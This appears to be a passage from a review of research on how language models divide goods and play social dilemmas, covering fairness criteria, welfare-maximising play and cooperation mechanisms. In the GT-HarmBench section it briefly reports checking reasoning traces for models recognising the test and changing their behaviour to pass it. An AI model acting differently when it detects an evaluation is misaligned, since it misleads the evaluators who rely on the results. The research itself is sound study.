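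Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good argument. The model's choice doesn't cause the other player's choice, and with the other player's action held fixed, defecting still earns one more point. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason this way and defected at every level of similarity. So two models can have the same selfish goal, reason carefully and still make opposite choices, because they infer different things about the other player's choice from their own.

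Claude Haiku 4.5's results are harder to explain. It cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but its cooperation rate fell back to zero at higher scores. If a similarity of 80% is a reason to cooperate, 100% should be a stronger reason, and neither a selfish nor a cooperative goal explains the reversal. The rates are rough because each setting had only ten samples, but a fall from 70% to zero is probably more than noise.

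The models were also poor at judging whether the similarity score was informative. In one condition, the prompt described the score as coming from die rolls or coin tosses, which provide no information about how the other player will act. Gemini and Claude responded to these scores much as they did to others. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised them as noise, but when the score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

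## What models choose when no criterion is named

In most of the experiments on reasoning, the model was a player trying to win points for itself. A model that selects an outcome for other players has nothing to win, so when the prompt doesn't name a criterion, the model has to supply one. Kwon and colleagues' No Objective baseline tested this by showing GPT-3 matrix games and asking which outcome the players should choose. GPT-3's answers were close to random.

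The evidence on newer models comes mostly from tasks in which the model divides goods, money or work. The same criteria apply, because a division gives each person a payoff, just as a cell in a matrix game does. The task is less similar, because a matrix game lists every outcome, while a model dividing goods has to construct one itself. With six goods, three people and the option to throw some goods away, there are 4,096 possible divisions. A model that doesn't propose the most equal division may prefer another, or it may never have found the most equal one.

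### Three goods for two people

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, designed a small problem in which the criteria disagree. Two people value three goods as follows:

| | Good A | Good B | Good C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |

Each good goes whole to one person or to nobody, and a person's payoff is the total value of the goods they receive. Hosseini and Khanna also use envy-freeness, a criterion that matrix games lack. A division is envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's goods to their own.

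| Criterion | Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | A and C | B | (80,40) |
| Maximin | A | B and C | (45,65) |
| Envy-freeness | A | B | (45,40) |
| Equality | C | A | (35,35) |

Throwing everything away would also satisfy equality and envy-freeness. Only the total-welfare and maximin divisions in the table are Pareto-optimal, since the other two waste a good.

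The allocation that maximizes total welfare is by far the easiest to find, because the model can take the goods one at a time and give each to whoever values it most. No such shortcut leads to the equal division, (35,35), which involves throwing away the good that person 2 values most. It is also reasonable to reject the equal division because both people would be better off with (45,40).

### Asked to decide, or to be fair

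Hosseini and Khanna tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the prompt didn't mention fairness and asked only for "an allocation" or the "most desirable" one, all four models chose a division with the greatest total welfare more often than any other kind. This held in the three-good problem and in the three other problems used for this comparison.

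Asking for the fairest division changed the answers. Hosseini and Khanna tested this with ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to people in 2007. They had each model answer each problem 100 times and stated in the prompt that there were no correct or incorrect answers. The table shows how often the answers met each criterion. One answer can meet several criteria. Equality here means the smallest achievable gap between the best-off and worst-off person.

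| | Total welfare | Pareto-optimality | Envy-freeness | Maximin | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4% | 45.8% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 68.7% | 40.9% | 33.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.0% | 54.1% | 51.1% | 24.1% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.2% | 71.0% | 25.8% | 13.6% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8% | 39.7% | 38.6% | 14.4% | 7.9% |

All four models reached the greatest total more often than people did and minimised inequality much less often. Three of them also gave more Pareto-optimal answers than people did. Gemini gave fewer, because over a quarter of its answers were neither fair nor efficient by any of these measures.

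Even so, the models clearly didn't judge fairness only by total value. In two of the problems, everyone placed a low value on one good, and the models, like the people, tended to throw it away to avoid envy, even though giving it to somebody would have raised the total.

In one problem with three people, 32.6% of human participants chose payoffs of (45,45,45), even though (48,60,52) was available and gives all three people more. GPT-4o chose the equal division once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. It's hard to fault the models for this, even if it makes them less like people.

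This defence doesn't apply to another problem, where 5 units of money make it possible to give everyone 45 without wasting anything. That division also satisfies maximin, and its total of 135 is only 5 below the maximum. Fifty-five percent of people chose it, but GPT-4o proposed it 8% of the time, Gemini 2% and the other two models never. The models weren't maximising the total either, since they reached the maximum in only 6% to 16% of their answers.

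### Naming equality and listing it

Asking for equality is one way to test whether the models were avoiding it. The next table shows how often each model satisfied an explicit request in the three-good problem.

| Criterion requested | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 88% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Maximin | 71% | 87% | 31% | 40% |
| Envy-freeness | 52% | 5% | 1% | 7% |
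| Equality | 16% | 12% | 1% | 1% |

The models almost always found the outcome with the greatest total and hardly ever found the equal division. Giving a model a persona that cared about a criterion made little difference overall. With the equality persona, GPT-4o found the equal division 26% of the time, Claude and Gemini 9%, and Llama 1%. These models' failure to produce an equal division when asked to be fair is therefore very weak evidence about whether they prefer one.

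Hosseini and Khanna then gave the models four or five finished divisions to choose from in each of five problems, so they no longer had to search for one, and asked them to pick the fairest. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in all but one. Llama and Gemini picked it in fewer than 2% of their answers. Gemini's most common choice was always a division with the greatest total.

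Claude's choices nearly reversed when it picked from a menu instead of constructing the division itself. In one problem, it proposed (47,48,43) in 77 of 100 answers when constructing the division, but mostly chose the equal division, (45,45,45), when the menu included both.

These results are probably the better guide to how a selector would choose, because a matrix game also offers a fixed menu of outcomes. They suggest that if the prompt asked for the fairest outcome of the game with payoffs (8,1), (2,2), (4,3) and (1,7), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would lean towards (2,2) and Gemini 1.5 Pro towards (8,1). This is a guess, because the menus tested contained divisions of goods among two or three people rather than outcomes of games.

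Another menu contained only unequal divisions. Two had a total of 115 and gaps of 10 and 15 between the best-off and worst-off person, while three had a total of 120 and gaps of 20 to 30. Gemini chose one of the 120s every time, which looks like a rule of maximizing the total. Llama chose one of them in 85 of 100 answers. GPT-4o chose one of the 115s in 54 answers and the least unequal of the 120s in the other 46, which looks like a compromise between the total and the gap.

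### Larger problems with no written reasoning

The pattern is less clear in larger problems. In *Don't Try This at Home*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide goods "fairly", without defining the word. Their main tests had two to eight people, five goods per person and random values from 0 to 10. They also used 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide things. The models had to return only the division, with no explanation or reasoning.

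The researchers scored envy with a looser test, envy-freeness up to one good. A division passes if anyone who envies another person would stop once a single good was removed from the other person's share. The researchers compared the models with simple procedures. One gives each good to whoever values it most, which always produces the greatest total value. In another, called round robin, people take turns picking their favourite remaining good.

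On the random problems, Claude's answers did better on envy than the first procedure's and had a higher total than round robin's. Claude therefore didn't treat "fairly" as meaning "with the greatest total", since its answers would then have resembled the first procedure's. GPT-4o matched that procedure on envy but had much lower totals in large problems. Gemini's totals were similarly poor, and it did even worse on envy. Because GPT-4o and Gemini did badly on both measures, they weren't trading equality for efficiency.

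Naming a goal had only small effects. When the prompt asked for the greatest total value instead of fairness, the total rose slightly for GPT-4o and Claude. Reaching the greatest total only requires giving each good to whoever values it most, so the best explanation for the models' shortfall is that they had to handle up to 40 goods without writing out their work. The models in Hosseini and Khanna's study, which could explain their answers and had only three goods to divide, reached the greatest total nearly every time.

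### A mayor who hands out work

The strongest claim that models favour efficiency comes from Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*. They had 20 models play the mayor of a small town, who assigns a series of tasks to 12 workers. There were 63 series, each with 50 tasks. The tasks were factual questions and mathematics problems, and the workers were smaller language models of varying ability. Workers earned a commission for each assignment, whether or not they answered correctly.

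The prompt told the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" and left the model to balance the two goals. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same number of tasks and approaches 1 when one worker gets them all. Efficiency was the number of correct answers per unit of computing cost. It measures what the town gets from the work, not what the workers earn, so it differs from total welfare as defined for matrix games.

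| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.637 | 47.61 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.594 | 53.89 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.46 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.415 | 44.26 |
| Random assignment | 0.817 | 33.80 |
| Rule favouring workers with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 |
| Rule favouring workers with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.19 |

All 20 models distributed work less equally than random assignment did. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation and accept severe inequality for the sake of productivity. But the inequality brought surprisingly little efficiency. Hunyuan-TurboS, the most efficient model, reached only a little over half the efficiency of the simple rule. GPT-5 had the most unequal distribution and the second-lowest efficiency.

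This is partly because several models relied too heavily on the workers' standard test scores, which were included in the prompt. They kept assigning work by those scores even when the results didn't justify it. Grok 4's assignments had a correlation of 0.88 with the initial scores but only 0.26 with the workers' actual returns. Its assignments were barely more efficient than random ones and considerably less equal, so a preference for efficiency over equality can't by itself explain them.

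Shi and colleagues also limited nine of the models to one sentence of reasoning per decision. They report that the models became more utilitarian, with less fairness and more efficiency. Their detailed figures (whose column headings seem to be misplaced) support only the drop in fairness. Fairness fell for eight of the nine models, but efficiency rose for only five. Hunyuan-TurboS's fairness fell from about 0.45 to 0.26 and its efficiency from 69 to 47. Limiting the reasoning seems to have made the models favour a few workers more heavily, without making them reliably better at picking the right ones.

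### Working back from choices to preferences

These results show why it is risky to infer a preference directly from behaviour. Economists usually write down a formula for what the chooser might value and look for the weights that best explain the choices. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, use a formula of this kind. Without its environmental term and a scaling constant, it is:

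U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − e|X − Y|

X is the chooser's payoff and Y is the other person's. The weight m applies to the payoffs themselves, and a is the share of m that goes to the other person's payoff. The weight e applies to equality, so a positive e means the chooser dislikes a gap between the payoffs. The absolute values of m and e add up to 1.

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin made simple choices between pairs of payoffs a standard tool for studying such weights. Suppose the chooser in a Dictator Game can pick (400,600) or (700,300) and receives the first amount. Both options total 1,000, so the choice can't reveal a taste for efficiency. A selfish chooser takes the 700. According to the formula, the chooser takes the 400 if:

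m(600a − 300) + 200e > 0

This choice can come from generosity or from dislike of unequal payoffs. A chooser who puts no weight on equality (e = 0) makes it only if a is above 1/2, which means caring more about the other person's payoff than their own. A chooser with no concern for the other person's payoff (a = 0) makes it only if e is above 0.6.

A second choice, between (500,500) and (400,900), can separate the two explanations. A chooser with a = 0.6 and e = 0 prefers (400,900), which gives it a utility of 700 rather than 500, while a chooser with a = 0 and e = 0.7 prefers (500,500).

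A selector receives nothing, so it makes sense to count both people equally by setting a to 1/2. The formula then has only one unknown, the weight on equality. In the three-good problem, each range of weights leads to a different division:

| Weight on equality (e) | Division selected |
|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | (80,40) |
| 0.20 to 0.45 | (45,65) |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | (45,40) |
| Above 0.60 | (35,35) |

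A single weight can't describe the choices of either GPT-4o or Claude. GPT-4o most often proposed (80,40) when asked for "an allocation", which implies a weight below 0.20. When asked to pick the fairest division from a menu, it usually chose (35,35), which implies a weight above 0.60. The mention of fairness may explain some of that change, but Claude reversed its choice between (47,48,43) and (45,45,45) even though it was asked for fairness both times.

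The formula can also mislabel a choice. A selector that follows maximin would choose (45,65), but because the formula has no maximin term, the selector would appear to place a moderate weight on equality. Correcting this mistake would require further problems in which maximin and the weighted formula select different divisions.

### Allowing for mistakes

The weights above assume that the chooser always picks the option with the highest utility. Abels and colleagues instead make the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(βU), so better options are more likely but not certain. If one of two options has a higher utility by d, the chooser picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). When β is 0, both options are equally likely, and as β grows, mistakes become rare. A separate lapse rate accounts for choices unrelated to the payoffs.

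Suppose a model picks (80,40) over (35,35) 70% of the time. This result alone can't show whether the model has a weak preference that it applies consistently or a strong one that it applies inconsistently. Varying the payoffs helps, because the point where the model switches options indicates the weight on equality, and the sharpness of the switch indicates β. Errors on easy questions help to reveal the lapse rate. One such question is (50,50) against (40,30), where the first option has both the larger total and the smaller gap.

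Abels and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They estimated weights from 15 sets of simple choice tasks and, separately, from three social dilemmas in which the model was a player. The weights from the simple tasks didn't consistently predict what the models did in the dilemmas. However, a model of behaviour fitted to one dilemma helped predict choices in the others, and allowing for mistakes and limited planning improved the predictions.

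The method still can't show where a mistake comes from. Abels and colleagues point out that β doesn't distinguish between a chooser that evaluates options badly and one that evaluates them well but picks somewhat at random. If a model makes the same mistake every time, as Grok 4 seems to have done with the workers' test scores, a formula could easily record it as a preference.

Testing a preference in a new setting offers some protection. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, use this idea to find instructions that make GPT-4o behave like people. They point out that an instruction to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 might reproduce people's offers perfectly when there is $20 to share, but makes no sense with $5. An instruction to be "self-interested but fair" could work for both. They therefore keep only instructions that also predict behaviour in games that weren't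 used to choose them. In 1,500 new games, the resulting agents assigned, on average, 1.54 times as much probability to the actions people took as GPT-4o did without the instructions. They aimed to predict people, but the same check would suit a model's own weights.

### A taste for efficiency or a habit of adding up

The models may produce large totals because they have a stable preference for efficiency, or because they follow a simple procedure that happens to produce efficient results. The explanations written by the models Hosseini and Khanna tested support the second reading. These models often handed out goods one by one to people who valued them highly, which tends to produce a large total even without a preference for efficiency.

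Layout also affects what the models choose, which suggests that their choices don't reflect a settled taste. When Hosseini and Khanna made the models answer in a format that listed each good with a space for its recipient, several of them more often gave goods to the person who valued them most. Cookson and colleagues found that all three of their models chose slightly more efficient allocations when the prompt grouped the values by good instead of by person. Both layouts make it easier to go through the goods one at a time.

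Habit better explains the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since both usually chose equality when it was listed on a menu of options. The evidence for a preference is stronger for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and somewhat weaker for Llama 3. Gemini favored the greatest total even when there were no goods left to hand out. But it could have been picking the option whose numbers had the largest sum, without treating that sum as a measure of anyone's welfare.

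Changing the units would test whether a model is maximizing the players' total payoff. Suppose we tell the model that, in the game with payoffs (8,1), (2,2), (4,3) and (1,7), each of the column player's points is worth ten of the row player's. A model maximizing the total should convert the points and choose (1,7), which is now worth 71 of the row player's points, while one that merely adds the printed numbers will still choose (8,1).

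Researchers could test the models' habit of assigning goods one at a time by using goods that are worth more together than separately. For example, person 1 might value each shoe of a pair at 10 and the pair at 20, while person 2 values a single shoe at 5 and the pair at 50. Giving each shoe to the person who values it more sends both to person 1, for a total value of 20, but giving both to person 2 produces the greatest total, 50. Neither Hosseini and Khanna nor Cookson and colleagues could observe this difference, because in their problems the value of a set of goods was always the sum of the individual goods' values.

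A third test would check for a stable switching point. Given a choice between (4,3) and (x,1), a selector that puts no weight on equality should switch to the second option when x passes 6, and one that gives equality a weight of 0.1 should switch when x passes about 7.1. If the selector's preference is stable, the weight estimated from this choice should also predict the switching point for other payoffs, and reordering the options shouldn't change the switching point.

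## What models choose when they play one side themselves

A model playing one side of a game controls only its own action, while a selector dividing goods between other people decides the whole result. The player therefore has to predict the other side's move, and it may give more weight to its own payoff than to the other's.

In the Stag Hunt with payoffs (4,4), (0,3), (3,0) and (2,2), the best choice depends on both the player's goal and how likely its partner is to hunt stag. Call that probability q. Hunting stag earns the player 4q on average, and hunting hare earns 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so a player who cares only about its own payoff does better with stag if q is above 2/3. For a player who wants the greatest total payoff, stag is worth 8q + 3(1 − q) and hare 3q + 4(1 − q), so the threshold is only 1/6. If both players think q is 1/2, the first will hunt hare and the second will hunt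 stag. A model that chooses hare may therefore be selfish, or it may just doubt that its partner will hunt stag, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

Chicken has the reverse problem, because a model that swerves may be considerate or merely cautious. Swerving gives the two players a combined payoff of 4 whatever the other does, while going straight gives them 4 if the other swerves and a crash if it doesn't. A player who wants the greatest total should therefore swerve, but so should a selfish player who thinks the other is more likely than not to go straight.

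### 1,535 stories about six games

Cobben and colleagues built GT-HarmBench to test players in situations where a bad outcome would do serious harm. They started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which lists 1,612 ways AI could cause harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 selected 604 risks that involve several parties whose choices affect each other, and matched each to the small games that could describe it, about three per risk.

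Four of the six games are the classic ones. In the fifth, Coordination, the players only need to choose the same option and don't care which. In the sixth, No Conflict, one action is best for each player whatever the other does, so the game tests whether models can follow the task.

GPT-5.1 then wrote 1,816 scenarios. Each has a first-person account of about 300 words for each side, names for the actions, and payoffs between −10 and 10. The accounts describe the payoffs in words. In one scenario, an executive must decide whether to wait for safety work to finish before launching an AI system that will manage power grids, and a competitor faces the same choice. The best outcome for the executive is to rush while the competitor waits, and the worst is to be the only one who waits. GPT-5.1 also scored every scenario for realism and for how well it fitted its game, and the researchers kept the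 1,535 that got at least 8 out of 10 on both.

Independent checks are important because one model chose the risks, wrote the stories and marked them. A program confirmed that the payoffs were in the right order for the intended game in 99.7% of scenarios, but this check did not cover the stories, which are what the models read. Two members of the research team read 30 of the stories without the payoffs and named the game in each. They agreed with each other on 26, which is reassuring, although 30 is a small sample. The researchers also looked for signs that models recognised the test and changed their behaviour to pass it, and found them in only 0.34% of 2,666 reasoning traces.

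Each model received the two accounts in separate prompts and chose an action for each side. Together the two choices give one of the four outcomes, so the model is effectively playing against a copy of itself, though the prompts don't mention this. Cobben and colleagues describe the model as an adviser who recommends an action to the person in the story. The results might differ if the model were acting for itself.

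### Three ways to measure welfare

Cobben and colleagues scored outcomes by the sum of the payoffs, by the lower payoff, and by the product of the players' gains over their lowest possible payoffs in the game. These measures agree in 90% of the scenarios, and all the disagreements are in Chicken.

The Chicken table used earlier shows why. Three of its outcomes have the same sum, but (2,2) ranks first by the lower of the two payoffs. It also ranks first by the product, since the lowest payoff in the table is 0 and 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. In the benchmark, mutual swerving alone has the greatest total in 61% of the Chicken scenarios, ties with another outcome for the greatest total in 33%, and has a smaller total than another outcome in 6%. Mutual cooperation has the greatest total in all 490 Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios.

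The results below use the sum. GPT-5.1 made up the payoffs, so Cobben and colleagues also redrew them at random while keeping each player's ranking of the outcomes. This hardly changed the order of the models, but it lowered their scores by 8 points on average, and the whole drop came from the game Chicken. The order of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the overall percentage.

### How often the two sides reached the best outcome

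Across 15 models, the two choices produced the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases. The table shows 11 of the models, the newest from late 2025.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Battle of the Sexes | Stag Hunt | Coordination | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
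| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
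| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

The score expected by chance depends on the game. Two players who each tossed a coin would score 0.25 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, but 0.50 in Coordination and the Battle of the Sexes. So 0.47 is well above chance in the Prisoner's Dilemma and slightly below it in the Battle of the Sexes.

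In the Battle of the Sexes, a model paired with itself fails to match if it picks its own favourite in both roles or gives way in both. To match, it has to rely on something that both players' descriptions of the game share, such as which option comes first or sounds safer. Scores in this game rose by 6 points when Cobben and colleagues paired different models, because some models pick their own favourite where others give way.

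In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides cooperated in 47% of cases and both defected in 32%. In most of the rest, the same model must have recommended cooperation to one side and defection to the other, so somewhat more than half of the individual choices were cooperative.

In the Stag Hunt, where GPT-5.2 scored low, both sides hunted stag in 31% of cases and both hunted hare in another 42%. Hunting hare is reasonable for a player who doubts its partner, so the low score doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 took advantage of anyone.

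Cobben and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general capability and its score. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, beat GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models. Yet Llama named the type of game correctly only 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among the six types, while Gemini 3 Flash did so 97% of the time. A model evidently doesn't need to understand a game's structure to score well. It might simply recommend whichever action sounds more responsible.

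The overall scores were stable, typically changing by less than 2 points when the researchers ran 13 of the models five more times on 278 scenarios.

### When the partner is a different model

Playing against a copy makes a cooperative model look better, because the copy cooperates too. Cobben and colleagues combined the recorded choices of different models to see what mixed pairs would do. This required no new runs because the prompts don't identify the opponent.

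Scores fell by 6 points on average, and the most cooperative models lost the most. Claude 4.5 Opus dropped from 0.88 to 0.67, while Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 0.35 to 0.39. Claude was the best partner for 12 of the 15 models, and Grok was the worst for 14.

A high score means that a model's advice serves the two sides jointly, but whether it serves the person who asked depends on what the other side's adviser recommends. If Claude advises the defence minister to limit autonomous weapons and Grok advises the rival to accelerate, the minister gets what the story calls his worst case by far.

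### What the reasoning traces mention

To study the reasoning behind the models' choices, Cobben and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 sort 12,255 reasoning traces from DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 30B, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by which of eight kinds of reasoning each contained. The researchers then compared traces from games that ended in the outcome with the greatest total payoff to traces from games that didn't.

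| Kind of reasoning | Difference in frequency when the outcome was best, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Total or collective welfare | +21 |
| Fairness or the worst-off party | +13 |
| AI safety | +10 |
| Maximising one's own payoff | −27 |

Two human experts also labelled 60 of the traces. All eight differences were in the same direction in their labels, although none was statistically significant for the second expert.

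These are correlations, and they could have several causes. The comparison pools four very different models. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned collective welfare most and also reached the best outcome most often, so part of the gap may reflect differences between Claude and the other models rather than between kinds of reasoning. The judge also read traces that may already have contained the decision, and an argument that ends in "limit" is easy to read as concern for everyone. Finally, a model may settle on an action first and find reasons for it afterwards. An experiment that added or removed one kind of argument and measured the effect on the choice would give much stronger evidence that the reasoning matters.

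### Taking the story away

The models' choices depend heavily on the stories. Cobben and colleagues repeated the test with the numerical payoffs added to each story, and then with the payoffs alone and the actions labeled A and B.

Adding the numbers lowered welfare-maximising play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by an average of 10.6 points across 14 models, and raised equilibrium play by an average of 7.7 points. Welfare-maximising play fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. It hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

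The stories already rank the outcomes in words, so the numbers add only the size of each payoff. Cobben and colleagues conclude that visible payoffs lead models to reason in a more self-interested way. That seems likely, though the payoff sizes may also have changed some answers.

When given only the payoffs, models played the equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma about 91% of the time. Most did so in nearly every game, but GPT-4o (about 30%) and Llama 3.3 70B (about 50%) lowered the average. The next table, calculated from the changes Cobben and colleagues report, shows how often two models reached the greatest total payoff with and without the story.

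| Game | Claude 4.5 Opus, story | Claude 4.5 Opus, payoffs only | Llama 3.2 3B, story | Llama 3.2 3B, payoffs only | Average change, 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 | −0.47 |
| Chicken | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.24 | +0.02 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Coordination | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 1.00 | +0.18 |
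| No Conflict | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.07 |

Claude went from almost always cooperating to never cooperating on both sides. Its choices clearly still depended on the payoffs, because it chose stag more often than before and always chose the right action in No Conflict. Its score in the Battle of the Sexes fell sharply, probably because the table gave the two sides no shared cue and each chose the action that led to its own preferred outcome.

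Llama 3.2 3B also played the equilibrium in essentially every bare Prisoner's Dilemma, but it chose the worse action in every No Conflict game. Its results look like those of a model that always answers B. If B usually means defecting, hunting hare and taking the worse option in No Conflict, that habit would produce the zeros and make two copies match every time in Coordination. So equilibrium play in a bare game doesn't always come from strategic thinking.

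Removing the story also removes the patients, voters or workers who, in many of the stories, would suffer if both sides defected. The payoffs cover only the two players. A model that recommends proper consent forms in a clinical trial may be responding to the risk to patients rather than to the total payoff for the two psychiatrists running the trial. Its choice would then maximise that total by coincidence.

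A selector needs only a table of bare payoffs, and a story would just make the numbers harder to find. A player has to supply its own goal when the table doesn't come with one. Claude's zero in the bare Prisoner's Dilemma therefore doesn't suggest that it would fail to name (2,2) if asked for the outcome with the greatest total. Cobben and colleagues tested whether models could name the game and find its equilibria, but didn't report testing whether the same models could name that outcome.

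### Whether defecting is a mistake

Game theorists usually assume that a payoff captures everything a player cares about, including any concern for others. On that assumption, defecting in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is the right choice. *CoopEval* makes the goal explicit by instructing each model to maximise its own points. All the newer models defected nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned first, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. Models that defected were following the prompt, so it would be odd to count defection against them.

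A model playing its own copy arguably ought to cooperate, since the copy will probably do the same. Kundu and colleagues found that several models accept this argument when the prompt says that the other player is very similar. The bare games don't include this information, so it would be unfair to mark a model down for not acting on it.

The choice could be called a failure because it may not be what users want. Both players end up with 1 instead of 2, and someone who pastes a table into a chat window may not share the game theorist's conventions. Models also seem to lack a consistent default when a prompt leaves out part of the goal. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested models in a bidding game and a game in which firms choose how much to produce. The models settled at the Nash equilibrium when told to maximise their profit in the current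 round only, but varied between short-term and long-term play when the prompt didn't say how many rounds to consider.

Defection in a bare game seems to reflect a reasonable reading of an incomplete question. It is a failure only if the user wanted the best joint outcome, and a user who wants that should say so. But no reading of No Conflict justifies the worse action. In the bare Stag Hunt, Llama 3.3 70B's two sides reached one of the two equilibria only about half the time, compared with 92% in the stories. When one side hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the result serves no goal that both share.

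### Advice, promises and contracts that bind one side

If the incentives lead players to defect, the natural remedy is to change the incentives or give the players more information. Cobben and colleagues tried five such mechanisms by adding a few sentences to the stories. They wrote each mechanism in four styles and tested it on six models. Without any mechanism, the models reached the greatest total 62% of the time.

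The most effective was a mediator, which raised that figure by 31 points to 93%. But the added text says that a respected independent mediator has recommended a particular action, and the researchers filled in the action that leads to the best outcome, so the model no longer has to work out the good outcome itself. The result shows that models usually follow good advice from a trusted source. Cobben and colleagues don't report a control in which the mediator recommends the harmful action. If models followed that advice just as often, the gain would reflect obedience more than concern for welfare.

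Yao and colleagues' cooperative result has a similar limitation. In their bidding game, two players each pay their bid and get a share of a resource in proportion to it. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each player, a player who bids x against y earns 2x/(x + y) − x. At the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each but earn 0.9. The models moved towards low bids and approached the highest total earnings, but the researchers' prompt included an explanation that lowering bids together would help everyone, and instructions to match low bids and punish high ones.

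Adding a contract to the stories raised welfare-maximising play by only 3 points. The other party has signed a binding agreement to cooperate, but the model isn't bound, so a selfish player in the Prisoner's Dilemma still does better by defecting.

In Chicken, contracts raised the crash rate from 6% to 38%. Each model read that the other had committed to swerve. A driver who is sure that the other will swerve does best by going straight, and often both did. Messages in which the other model only promised to swerve raised the crash rate to 26%. Part of the increase comes from the design of the test, because each prompt described a commitment that the other model knew nothing about, whereas a driver who had agreed to swerve in a real contract would know it.

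### Mechanisms that change the game for everyone

*CoopEval* uses mechanisms that apply to all players. Its four games are the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, a three-player public goods game, a game in which one player decides whether to trust another with an investment, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player can gain by slightly undercutting the other's price.

In its version of mediation, the models propose mediators and vote on them. A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good rule is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If both delegate, each earns 2, whereas defecting against a player who delegates earns 1. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating gives the same result as defecting, so even a selfish player loses nothing by delegating.

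A contract here is a set of payments between the players. Suppose anyone who defects must pay the other player 2 points. The outcome (3,0) becomes (1,2) and (0,3) becomes (2,1), while (1,1) stays the same because the payments cancel. The total payoff of each outcome is unchanged, but each player now earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so a selfish player would cooperate.

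With repetition, the same two players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round, so they play five rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, a player who always cooperates earns 10 points on average. A player who always defects earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 7. With reputation, the last mechanism, players get a new partner every round but see what that partner did before.

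The table uses a scale from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates. The first column averages over all combinations of the models. The second gives the result of a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
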